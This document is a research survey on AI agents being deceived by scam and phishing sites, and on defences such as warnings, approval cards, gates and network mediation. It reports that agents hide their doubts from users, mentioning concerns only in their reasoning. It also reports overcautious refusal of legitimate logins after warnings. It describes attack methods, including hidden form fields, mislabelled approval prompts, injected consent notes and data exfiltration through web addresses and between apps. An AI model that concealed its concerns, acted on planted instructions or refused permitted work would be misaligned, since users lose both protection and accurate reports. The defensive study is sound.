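If the models can recognise scams, they may only need a reminder to check for them. Wu and colleagues tested this on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash by adding one sentence to the user's request. It warned that some sites might be scams and told the agent to check before paying or sharing details.

In this experiment, a one-sentence warning cut the deception rate by 24 points, from about 25% to between 1% and 2%. In payment scams, the rate fell from 34% to 2%. Without the warning, these models had named a risk and gone ahead anyway in 132 episodes. With it, the agent stopped and alerted the user in 130 of them, which almost closed the detection-action gap.

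Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 percentage points, or five failures in 159 attempts, four of them by Qwen. That is too few failures to estimate the drop precisely.

A different sentence, which told the agents that their payments were real and irreversible, had almost no effect. It changed 77 episodes from deceived to detected, but changed 61 from detected to deceived. The agents apparently needed a reason to think about scams, which higher stakes didn't give them.

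*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a vendor's test of whether agents fall for scams during office work. The test covered eight models in 30 scenarios, with three runs each. Giving the agents a 1,200-word document of security advice cut critical failures, such as entering a password on a phishing page, from 287 to 10. The models' safety scores rose from a range of 35–92% to 95–99%.

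Much of the advice was about timing. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted the user's password and only then pointed out that the address was fake. When given the document's advice to check a link's domain before opening it, Opus flagged the link while summarising the inbox.

These results are promising, but 1Password wrote both the advice and the scenarios. At first, every model forwarded meeting notes with passwords buried in them, and the advice includes a rule about reading content before sharing it. Meller says the advice mentions no scenario from the benchmark, but an independent test would be more convincing. The published scores also don't show how often agents with the advice refused legitimate work.

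General advice helped much less in CredLeakBench's login tasks. For five of the models, the table gives the share of phishing runs in which the model leaked account information.

| Model | No guidance | General safety advice | Official domain supplied, with an instruction to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 53.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
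| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 70.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 75.5% | 20.3% |

The services in this test were fictional, and only the agents in the last column knew the official domains. Without them, even a careful agent could not always tell a wrong domain from the right one, so some of the leakage in the first two columns came from missing information rather than bad judgement.

Supplying the domain helped a great deal, and for four of these five models it also increased the number of legitimate logins. But ordinary code can compare two domain names and check for encryption. The agents also tended to check only the domain name. One in eight phishing pages had the right domain but an unencrypted connection, the same proportion as Sonnet 5's remaining leak rate of 12.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found that these pages got past agents even when the agents were explicitly told to check the domain.

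A warning from the user helps some models tell unsafe sites from legitimate ones, but it mostly makes others reluctant to act. When users asked GPT-5 mini to vet the site first, its leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but it left 46.9% of legitimate logins unfinished, up from none. With the same request, Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 56.2% to 18.8%, and it still finished every legitimate login.

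A warning seems to work best when the page contains evidence that the agent can find if it looks. ScamWorld guaranteed such evidence. With Scammer4U's prompts, by contrast, about half of sessions still leaked data, and *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* found leaks even when agents had explicit instructions not to share sensitive data. Scammers who target agents can also remove evidence that people would have ignored.

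### The user's request as permission

In 317 of the 354 cases where deceived agents in ScamWorld expressed concern, they justified going ahead by citing the user's request. One agent, asked to book a rental, questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Others paid a 200-rouble fee to release a 100-rouble bonus, or a non-refundable loan fee to someone's personal account. They described the terms accurately and treated them as part of the job.

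Suppose the customer in the refund example writes, "Claim my refund, and pay up to $10 for return postage if you have to." The fake page asks for an $8 "release fee", payable to a private account. One agent might decide that $8 is within the limit and pay. Another might decide that the customer agreed only to postage. Both have seen the same suspicious fee, but they disagree about what the customer authorised.

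On 105 tasks in the experiment, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. In 1,230 of the 1,700 episodes that ended in detection, the agent stated that the user's request did not authorise the site's terms. The agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes of their decisions. There was no clear association between the user having set a budget and the agent going ahead after reporting a concern.

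To fix this problem, developers would have to train agents to treat a request as permission for the task, not for whatever terms a website adds. Recognising scams better would not be enough, since the agent has already recognised the risk. The one-sentence warning suggests that this training is achievable, because it makes clear that the user's permission has limits.

The user may never learn that the agent had doubts. In 220 of the episodes where the agent was deceived, it had a concern about the specific site. In 164 of those, the concern appeared in its reasoning but in none of the messages it wrote alongside its actions.

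### Has credential leakage fallen?

Scammer4U's agents leaked critical data in 54.5% to 93.1% of sessions without guidance. Six months later, ScamWorld's agents took the final action in 2% of scams that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for the lower figure to show that newer models have almost solved the problem.

| | Scammer4U | ScamWorld |
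|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Sites | 91, which the researchers designed | 363, rebuilt from reported scams |
| What the sites sought | Critical data such as Social Security numbers, cards and passwords | Mostly payments, with some requests for credentials, cards or wallet access |
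| Evidence of fraud | Blatant on some sites, subtle on others | Always visible before the final action |
| What counted as failure | Any critical data reached the attacker's server | The agent took the task's final action |

The difference in scoring alone could hide leaks. Suppose an agent enters a card number on the second page of a scam, becomes suspicious on the fourth, and stops with a warning. Scammer4U's rule counts this as a leak, while ScamWorld's rule counts it as a detected scam because the agent never took the final action.

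CredLeakBench gives a more direct reason for doubt because it shares a model with each of the other benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived by 6% of ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites, yet it leaked account information in 49.9% of CredLeakBench's phishing runs when the user had asked it to log in, and in 83.3% of those without guidance. Even with the unencrypted pages left out, Luna leaked in about 44% of runs, so those pages don't explain the gap. CredLeakBench is also the only test that included both Luna and GPT-5 mini, the older model from Scammer4U, which leaked slightly less often than Luna (45.8% against 49.9%).

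Researchers could settle the question by running the older and newer models on both sets of sites, with the same harness, user profile and instructions, and counting a failure whenever critical data reached the attacker's server. They would also need legitimate versions of the sites to check that a model with a low leak rate still completes ordinary work.

A small first step would be to run Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash without guidance on Scammer4U's 91 sites, five times per site, for a total of 1,365 sessions. If they leaked far less than their predecessors did on the same sites, that would be evidence of progress. If they leaked at similar rates, the low figure in ScamWorld would mostly reflect its sites and scoring.

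### Scams that ask only for a payment

A filter that looks for sensitive data is weakest against payment scams. Suppose the fake refund page drops the card and Social Security fields and asks only for an $8 "processing fee" from the customer's saved account balance. The payload then contains only an amount and a confirmation, so the filter finds no critical data. Even if the page does ask for a card number, that doesn't distinguish it from legitimate shops, which ask for one too.

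ScamWorld suggests that these are also the scams that agents handle worst. The odds of deception were about ten times higher when a task involved a request for money, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 22.2). They were more than twice as high when the site had a plausible domain under its own brand. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services requesting an ordinary payment.

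Wu and colleagues recommend checking the material terms of a transaction before the final action. This check could run at the same point as a submission filter, but it would have to recognise, for example, that a deposit doesn't count towards the rent. A language model can often do this, but a fixed rule would struggle.

The two views could be combined. Code outside the agent would pause every payment until a separate model session had answered the question used in ScamWorld's direct test, whether the site is legitimate or a scam. Wu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and a scammer could write text to mislead the second session too. But the 97% recognition rate came from asking that question, and the agent could not skip it because the code would enforce the pause.

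## The view that the user should approve sensitive submissions

On this view, the agent does the routine work but stops before it sends critical data, such as a Social Security number, and the user decides whether the site gets it. Code that can pause a payment for review by a second model can also pause it for the user's approval.

The main argument is that the user knows things that neither the agent nor a filter can look up, such as whether they applied for a bank account or whether a shop owes them money. The user also can't undo submitting a Social Security number, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed software practitioners, found that practitioners care whether they can undo an agent's action and whether it matches what they wanted.

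Asking the user also does less harm than a wrong refusal, which can end the task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of an approval prompt and found median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds.

Code outside the agent has to decide when to ask the user for approval. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, recommend a confirmation step before sensitive actions, although it somewhat reduces the agent's autonomy. But they found that an agent may skip this step when planted text makes a harmful action look like part of the task. OpenAI's Operator normally asked before actions such as submitting a form, but was more likely to go ahead without asking when the user added, "I'm stepping away for coffee, take care of it".

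### Approval by habit

People who see many prompts may stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to the permission screens they saw when installing an app. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. But in a 2013 study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that some designs worked much better than others.

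The most recent evidence comes from programming agents, which ask for permission often. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. In a more worrying test, described by Hyrax, a website that covered Anthropic's switch to auto mode, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of their poor results, since they missed more than four in five dangerous commands even at the start.

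Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about programming agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A submission filter would ask less often than a programming agent does, but fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts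 each instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The groups aren't strictly comparable, because people with rules saw only the actions their rules didn't cover. Approval also wasn't always a mistake. Of those who decided on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

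Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices. Twenty participants saw each version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
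| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a lot. The difference between the last two rows is uncertain because the groups were small. Even with the best prompt, people whose only job was to review requests approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

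In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people who were busy with other work and didn't know that an attacker had compromised their agent. Only 2.7% correctly identified the deception when the screen carried a fixed notice, compared with 17.2% when an alert interrupted them. Interrupting people helped most when the facts were easy to check. In a search task, the share who noticed any risk rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants took the alerts as a sign that the system was safe.

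A good prompt would interrupt the customer and show the facts needed to decide whether to approve the submission. For the refund form, those facts are the server's address and the Social Security number.

### Prompts that misdescribe the action

Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the prompt misdescribes it. Irshad and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden form fields make it transfer 5,000 to a stranger. If the prompt copies the button's label, the user is asked to approve "Save draft", which is what they wanted. Security researchers call this kind of attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

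An approval prompt written by the agent has the same weakness. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested 15 language models as approvers. They refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they read a card that trusted code had built from the action itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. People would probably catch fewer attacks than the models because they get tired and distracted, but no approver can catch something that the description leaves out.

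An incomplete approval card is risky too. With a simulated human approver, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% when the card was complete. Attacks that relied on repeated requests were harder to stop, succeeding 45% to 60% of the time even with limits on how often the agent could ask.

### The Verifiable Action Card

In September 2026, Irshad and colleagues published a design in which neither the agent nor the page writes the prompt. The Verifiable Action Card works in four steps:

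1. **Read the form.** When the agent is about to submit something, code reads the form directly, including its hidden fields. It records the type of action, the true destination, the recipient, the amount and any uploaded file.
2. **Compare it with the user's instruction.** The code rates the action as high-risk if it contains an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned. It does the same if the user asked only for information, such as a summary.
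3. **Ask the user.** The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't change it. Denial is the default. A high-risk action carries a warning, while a routine one needs a single tap.
4. **Check again at dispatch.** Just before the data leaves, code compares the outgoing request with what the user approved. If they differ, it stops the request and shows the card again.

The last step is needed because a script on the page can change the form after the user clicks "Approve". European payment rules deal with the same problem for remote payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that the rules tie the payer's approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid.

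For the "Save draft" button, the card would show a transfer of 5,000 to an unknown recipient. The refund form works less well. Suppose the customer wrote, "Claim my refund for the shoes." The published algorithm would produce roughly this card:

| Part of the card | Refund form |
|---|---|
| Action | Submit |
| Destination | The stranger's server |
| Recipient | The customer's own email address |
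| Amount | None |
| Card number and Social Security number | Not shown |

The algorithm treats any email address in the form as the recipient, so it picks the customer's own address. It has no field for a card number or a Social Security number. The customer would see an unfamiliar destination but not the data being sent there.

The risk rating might not help either. Irshad and colleagues write that the card flags an unexpected destination, but their published rule doesn't test for one, and they suggest such a test only as an option for stricter settings. The customer did ask for a refund and the form contains no amount, so only the customer's email address could trigger a warning. The rule might count that address as an outside recipient, since the instruction didn't mention it, but the paper doesn't define "outside" precisely enough to tell. If it does count, an honest form would trigger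 the same warning.

These gaps look fixable. The code already reads every field, so the approval card could show the question "Send your card number and Social Security number to this address?" The check at dispatch would also have to cover the destination and the whole payload. One passage in the paper limits this check to the recipient and the amount, which would miss a script on the refund form that switches servers after approval. Another passage adds the destination and the type of action.

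### How well the card worked

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. A local server hosted the pages and recorded what the agents submitted.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The card caused no false blocks. The agents failed about a fifth of legitimate tasks even without any confirmation, so the 78% completion rate mostly reflects their own limits. The card appeared often, with 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task.

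The paper gives two ranges for attack success without the card. The per-model results support the abstract's range of 68% to 100%. The other range, 80% to 100%, fits only without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest rate. The 100% comes from a model with seven trials in total. Only two models ran all 24 scenarios, and the others ran a smaller set.

The statements about changing pages also seem to conflict, but they refer to different amounts of testing. The researchers tested one attack that changed the payee after approval, and the card stopped it with a check at dispatch. They leave testing a wide range of page changes to future work.

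The biggest limitation is that no people took part. A simple program played the user, denying every action that the card rated high-risk and approving the rest. The zero result therefore shows that the card's rules caught the attacks in the test, but not that a real person would have refused them.

The legitimate tasks also suited the rules, because each form either stayed on the same site with no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. In ordinary shopping, the final amount can differ from the one the user gave. If a user orders shoes for $60 and the shop adds $5 postage, the rule would treat an honest purchase as high-risk because the user never mentioned the $65 total.

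### When the agent can click "Approve"

An approval step gives no protection if the agent can give the approval itself. Many online services have a consent screen where the account holder approves another company's access to the account. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, showed that browser agents will click the approve button on these screens themselves.

In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. According to a two-sentence note on the page, the export was blocked until someone cleared an "access review". The agent followed the link and approved an outside app's access to the user's account. In another scenario, the agent registered an attacker's web address to receive the account's billing data. Across 73 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the unauthorised action succeeded every time.

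A stricter instruction helped only somewhat. When Hossen told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. A consent page that asked the reader to review the details before approving made no difference.

The agent must therefore be unable to give the approval itself. The Verifiable Action Card places the approval in the browser's interface, separate from the web page. But some agents control the mouse across the whole screen and might be able to click the card unless the system blocks them.

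Hossen's solution is a gate at the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorises, such as one named app and one named account. It rejects everything else. The agent sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, and the gate rejected it each time. All 73 authorised runs went through.

The gate also blocked a subtler mistake by Haiku, which tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs where the task named one account and the page asked for access to another. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and never tried to approve the request.

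These results depend on a correct statement of what the user authorised. Hossen either wrote that statement by hand or extracted it with code that recognised two fixed forms of request. Real requests are vaguer. "Claim my refund" names neither a server nor the data to send, so a gate this strict would reject the real shop's form as well as the fake one. The customer would have to say something like, "Send my name and email to the refund page at this address." Software that filled in the missing details could get them wrong, and would then block a wanted submission or allow a harmful one.

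The attack can still reach the user after the gate blocks a submission. In 49 of 53 blocked runs with the consent screen, the agent advised the user in its final answer to approve the access review. A user who followed this advice would complete the attack themselves. The service or browser should therefore tell the user what it blocked instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### What a study with real users would have to measure

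The most important figure is how often people approve harmful submissions when such submissions are rare. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept participants more alert than they would be at home. The researchers recommend varying that share in future studies.

Rare attacks require a large study. To estimate an approval rate to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need up to

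1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

independent encounters with a harmful submission. If one prompt in 100 is harmful and each participant meets one, that means 385 people and 38,500 decisions for each version of the prompt.

Participants should be busy with a realistic task and unaware that the study is about security, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The researchers would compare a prompt written by the agent, the published card and a card that also lists critical data. For each, they would record harmful approvals, refusals of legitimate submissions and the time per decision. They would also need to track how these measures change as participants see more prompts, and how many participants turn the prompts off.

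Hossain and colleagues also recommend a test in which some participants see a card that is wrong or incomplete. People who learn to trust the card may stop looking for what it leaves out, such as the Social Security number on the refund form.

The study should also test whether people do better when the system asks them only about unclear cases, as Hossain and colleagues favour. In a separate test without people, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs, but in only 6 of 120 when code blocked both clear violations and uncertain cases. On the refund form, code could block the Social Security number. If an honest shop sent the customer to an unfamiliar payment company, the system could ask the customer before releasing the card number.

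## Does everything that leaves pass through the filter?

A filter can block the Social Security number only if the refund form's submission passes through it. The approval card and Hossen's gate depend on the same condition, which security engineers call complete mediation. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, credits the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The principle requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

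For an agent that holds a user's profile, complete mediation means checking every submission, whichever route it takes. A check on web forms doesn't protect a card number if the agent can send it another way. The principle also discourages reusing old decisions to save time, because circumstances may have changed.

Claims of complete coverage are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel, the core that controls access to files and the network. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the system checked all 123 paths. The author has since withdrawn that claim and disclosed six unchecked paths.

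### The routes out

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. They compare these routes with eight set-ups, from no control at all to a monitor in the kernel. A control can check only the actions that cross the point where it sits, and five of the routes bypass every set-up except the kernel monitor:

- file and network operations that the harness performs directly
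- requests to a helper program on the same machine, which may pass data on
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes that keep running after the check
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The kernel monitor covers nearly every route, but it doesn't record what was sent. Its records could show that the agent's computer had contacted a stranger's server, but not that the message contained a Social Security number. Controls closer to the agent can read the content but miss more routes.

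Most of this comparison comes from analysis rather than testing. The test workload used four of the 15 routes, and the results matched the predictions for those four.

A browser agent that can only click and type has fewer ways to send data out than one that also has a command line or a tool for fetching web pages. Many agents have these tools, and each needs its own check. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which describes a proxy for tool calls, states that its mediation is complete only if the agent has no direct command line and no built-in web tools. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) similarly notes that a wrapper, which is code around a tool that runs before the tool does, covers only the tools that developers remember to wrap. If the operating system forces all network traffic through the check, a forgotten tool cannot bypass it over the network, but files and local channels between programs still need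 separate controls.

### Five places to put the check

A filter for web submissions could sit in at least five places. It could wrap the function that clicks or types, or run in a tool gateway, which is a server between the agent and its tools. Some agent programs also offer a hook, which runs the operator's own code before each tool call. The browser could check a form just before submitting it, or a network proxy could check the traffic on its way out.

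The first four handle the data before the browser encrypts it. A proxy receives the data after encryption, so it can read the payload only if the operator has set it up to decrypt the traffic.

| Position | What it can read on the refund form | True destination | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the tool function | Values the agent types, one field at a time | Usually not | Fields the page filled in itself; anything sent without that tool |
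| Tool gateway | The same, if the browser is behind the gateway | Usually not | The same, plus tools outside the gateway |
| Hook in the agent program | Whatever the program reports about the tool call | Only if the call includes an address | Fields the page filled in; side effects of a call it has allowed |
| Browser's form handling | All field names and values, including hidden ones | Yes | Data that a script sends without submitting the form |
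| Network proxy without decryption | Nothing | Server's name or network address | The whole payload |
| Network proxy with decryption | All names and values, but not which fields were hidden | Yes | Data that the page encrypted itself; transfers within the device |

A wrapper could stop the agent from typing a Social Security number into the refund page or any other site. It couldn't enforce "send the card number only to the shop", because the click on "Submit" includes a screen position but not the site's address. The browser has both the card number and the address, so it could enforce that rule.

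A check that runs only when the form is submitted would miss a script that sends each value as the agent types it, as in the Environmental Injection Attack. A decrypting proxy would receive the script's requests. The most promising arrangement for a browser agent is therefore a check in the browser, where the fields and their context are available, backed by a proxy for requests it misses.

Two layers don't always back each other up, however. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) studies a guard that reads each proposed action, paired with a sandbox that limits which files and connections the action can reach. The guard can check the text of a command or the body of a request, while the sandbox can check only which boundary the action tries to cross. When the guard approves a request that the sandbox would block, the harness sends the request itself, so a mistaken approval overrides the sandbox.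 Even though the guard has access to the body, a rule that checks only the address will miss sensitive data there.

### One policy at four points

Operators who install checks in several places expect one policy to mean the same thing at each of them. Shaw tested this expectation on Oathpost, Shaw's own control system for agents. Oathpost can intercept an action at a wrapper, a tool gateway, a hook or a network proxy. Each one sends a description of the action to the same decision service, which returns "allow" or "deny".

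The test used 1,540 cases, with the decision service's answers to the wrapper's requests as the baseline. Wherever another point could present a case to the service, the answer was compared with the baseline, including the reasons and the audit record. All 1,865 comparisons matched.

The trouble was in the cases that never became comparisons:

| | Tool gateway | Hook | Network proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
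| Cases it could present, of 1,540 | 345 | 347 | 1,173 |
| Cases about the destination, of 859 | 3 | 3 | 831 |
| Median time per decision | 91.8 ms | 43.9 ms | 54.7 ms |

These figures make the gateway and the hook look worse than they are. The way the test software used them caused 878 of the gateway's 1,195 missing cases and 857 of the hook's 1,188. With a different configuration, both could check some destinations. The proxy's own limits caused all 367 of its missing cases.

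When a call's destination is missing, Oathpost marks the destination rule as "not applicable" and allows the call, even if the policy is a list of permitted destinations. Suppose an operator lets the agent send data only to the shop and the bank, but enforces this at a gateway that doesn't receive destinations. The refund form would go to the stranger's server, and the log would record that the rule didn't apply. Blocking every call without a destination would be safer, but this gateway would then block every call. A destination rule therefore has to run somewhere that receives the destination.

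The proxy also has a gap. According to Shaw, it passes on the destination and the top-level fields of a request written in JSON, a common data format. Ordinary web forms don't use JSON, so by this description the proxy would check where the refund form was going but not whether it contained a Social Security number.

The hook also failed to query the decision service in five cases, because a number in the request was too large for its code to process. Under the strict setting it blocked the call but left no decision record, while under the default setting it passed the call on to the agent program's own permission check. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes could exploit this kind of fault without changing the policy.

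Such faults can stay hidden for a long time. When Shaw deliberately made the interception points drop the details of a request, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases. Only a comparison with the original request revealed the loss. A filter that drops the Social Security field would likewise seem to work on every form where that field didn't affect the decision.

Shaw designed the system, the tests and the faults, and ran everything on one laptop with artificial requests. The exact proportions probably won't carry over to other products, but their developers can use the test as a checklist.

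### Forcing traffic through one exit

A proxy achieves little if the agent can connect to the internet without it. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) addresses this problem for programming agents, which can run almost any command on a computer. It controls network traffic in two layers.

The first layer works on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Whenever a program that the agent started tries to open a connection, the kernel pauses the program and refers the request to AgentBouncer, which allows connections only to the proxy or to the machine the program runs on.

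The first layer can't distinguish a safe connection from a harmful one, because installing a software package and sending a password to a thief both appear as an encrypted connection to an IP address. The second layer therefore allows or blocks each request individually. The proxy decrypts the traffic and extracts the method, the full URL and the body. A preset list or an earlier decision settles most cases, and a language model judges whether the remaining requests are safe and necessary for the task.

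In one test attack, a hidden program read a configuration file and tried to send the file's contents to an unfamiliar server. The model usually let the program read the file, which was harmless on its own, but denied every attempt to send the data.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks, which included deleting files and taking over the machine as well as stealing data. The attack success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%. When it wasn't under attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its programming tasks, about the same as the 71.47% it solved without AgentBouncer. The system denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because most programs could carry on without what it had denied. The average task took 47 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0036.

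A comparison with AgentSentinel, an older defence, shows why the second layer needs the full request. AgentSentinel also uses a language model to classify network connections, but that model doesn't receive the web address or the body of the request. It classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while AgentBouncer did so in two. AgentSentinel acts only after an event has happened, so in some attacks part of the stolen data had already reached the attacker when it stopped the program.

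AgentBouncer has weak points too:

- Two of the 36 successful attacks got through because the system reused an earlier approval, the shortcut that complete mediation warns against.
- Connections to the same machine are exempt, which is safe only if any local program that could pass the data on is under the same control.
- For connections that don't use web protocols, the model receives only the server and port number.
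- The model reads the agent's explanation of each tool call, so it fails the stricter tests of independence. Attacks that had altered the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others.

Joos and Pradel didn't test browser agents. The network layers could work much the same way for a browser, and on the refund page the proxy would receive the stranger's address and the whole payload. It would still have to decide whether a shop might need them.

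### Rules for requests instead of clicks

Browser agents pose an extra problem. A rule about clicks means very little, because clicking the same spot might open an email on one page and delete it on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that even a rule against visiting a particular site was easy to get around. When they stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it reached the site by clicking a search engine result.

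Their solution is to write rules for the HTTP requests that clicks produce. A request to a shop's order address means "place an order" wherever the button was on the screen. CELLMATE works in four steps:

1. **Describe the site.** The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" or "place order".
2. **Write the rules.** The developers or another trusted party write policies for these actions, for example "allow an order up to a set amount".
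3. **Choose the rules for the task.** A language model picks the policies that the user's request needs, without reading any web pages, and the user confirms them.
4. **Check each request.** A browser extension looks up every outgoing request and allows it, blocks it or tests a condition such as the price.

Some conditions depend on information that the request doesn't contain. Amazon's order request, for instance, leaves out the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page beforehand. CELLMATE can also count orders, because a $50 limit on the order total would still let an agent place two $49 orders.

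In a case study on the programming site GitLab, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had fully taken over the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens, when the user had asked the agent only to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

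All 12 attacks used actions the policy prohibited, so the result shows the enforcement works but not how many real attacks it would stop. CELLMATE can't prevent the misuse of an allowed action, such as putting a secret in a permitted comment. It also depends on choosing the right policies. Three models chose correctly in over 94% of tasks. For the 32 shopping tasks with a limit such as a maximum price, they got both the policy and the limit right 81% to 97% of the time.

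Like Hossen's gate, CELLMATE would refuse the request "Claim my refund for the shoes" because it names no site. CELLMATE's protection against a fake shop depends on the customer giving the real address. If the customer pasted a link from a scam email, CELLMATE would treat the scammer's site as part of the task.

CELLMATE also doesn't inspect WebSockets, the two-way connections that many sites keep open for live updates. If a site's developers leave an action out of the sitemap, users have no more protection for that action than they would without CELLMATE. The extension relies on no other extension interfering with requests. Building the check into the browser would remove that dependence, but only browser makers can offer that to most users. A check on the network would be hard to bypass, but it might affect traffic unrelated to the agent.

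### Data in a web address

An agent can leak data without submitting a form. To load a page, the browser sends the page's address to the server, and the address can contain data. If an attacker persuades the agent to open an address that includes the customer's card number, the number ends up in the server's records. Loading an image or previewing a link has the same effect, and the customer may not notice. A filter that checks only forms would miss all of these leaks.

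According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the site's author reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* described the company's current defence. An agent may load an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. The index has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the agent must look for a different source, or the user must see a warning and approve loading the address.

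OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and decided it was not enough, because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor to another one. A check on the first address alone would miss the final destination. A strict list would also produce many false warnings, and users could get into the habit of clicking through them.

The rule's advantage is that nobody has to recognise a scam or a secret. Chrome's limit on model-generated addresses, described earlier, is similar. But OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak data through the address itself, and the page may still be deceptive. The fake refund page could have a public address that is already in the index, and the form would send its data in the body of the request, which the rule doesn't cover. In principle, even the agent's choice among several public addresses could reveal something.

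The rule can also flag legitimate links. A shop's refund email may link to an address that includes the customer's order number, and no public index should contain that address. The customer would then see a warning and have to approve the link to reach the genuine page.

Checking the agent's reply to the user can miss data that leaves in its network requests. In 480 runs with one small model, *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that checks on the reply missed 95% of successful leaks, which showed only in the requests. An agent can send the card number to a stranger and then write an accurate summary of the shop's refund policy, and no check of that summary, however thorough, would reveal the leak.

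### From one app to another

On a phone, an agent can hand over data without making any web request itself. *Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng et al., 2026) gives an example similar to the refund form, in which a user asks an agent to check a refund in a shopping app. The app requires "refund account verification", so the agent opens the banking app, reads the card number and balance, and types them into the shopping app.

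Phones normally prevent one app from reading another's private data, and that protection still works here. The agent gets around it by doing what a person could do, in one of three ways:

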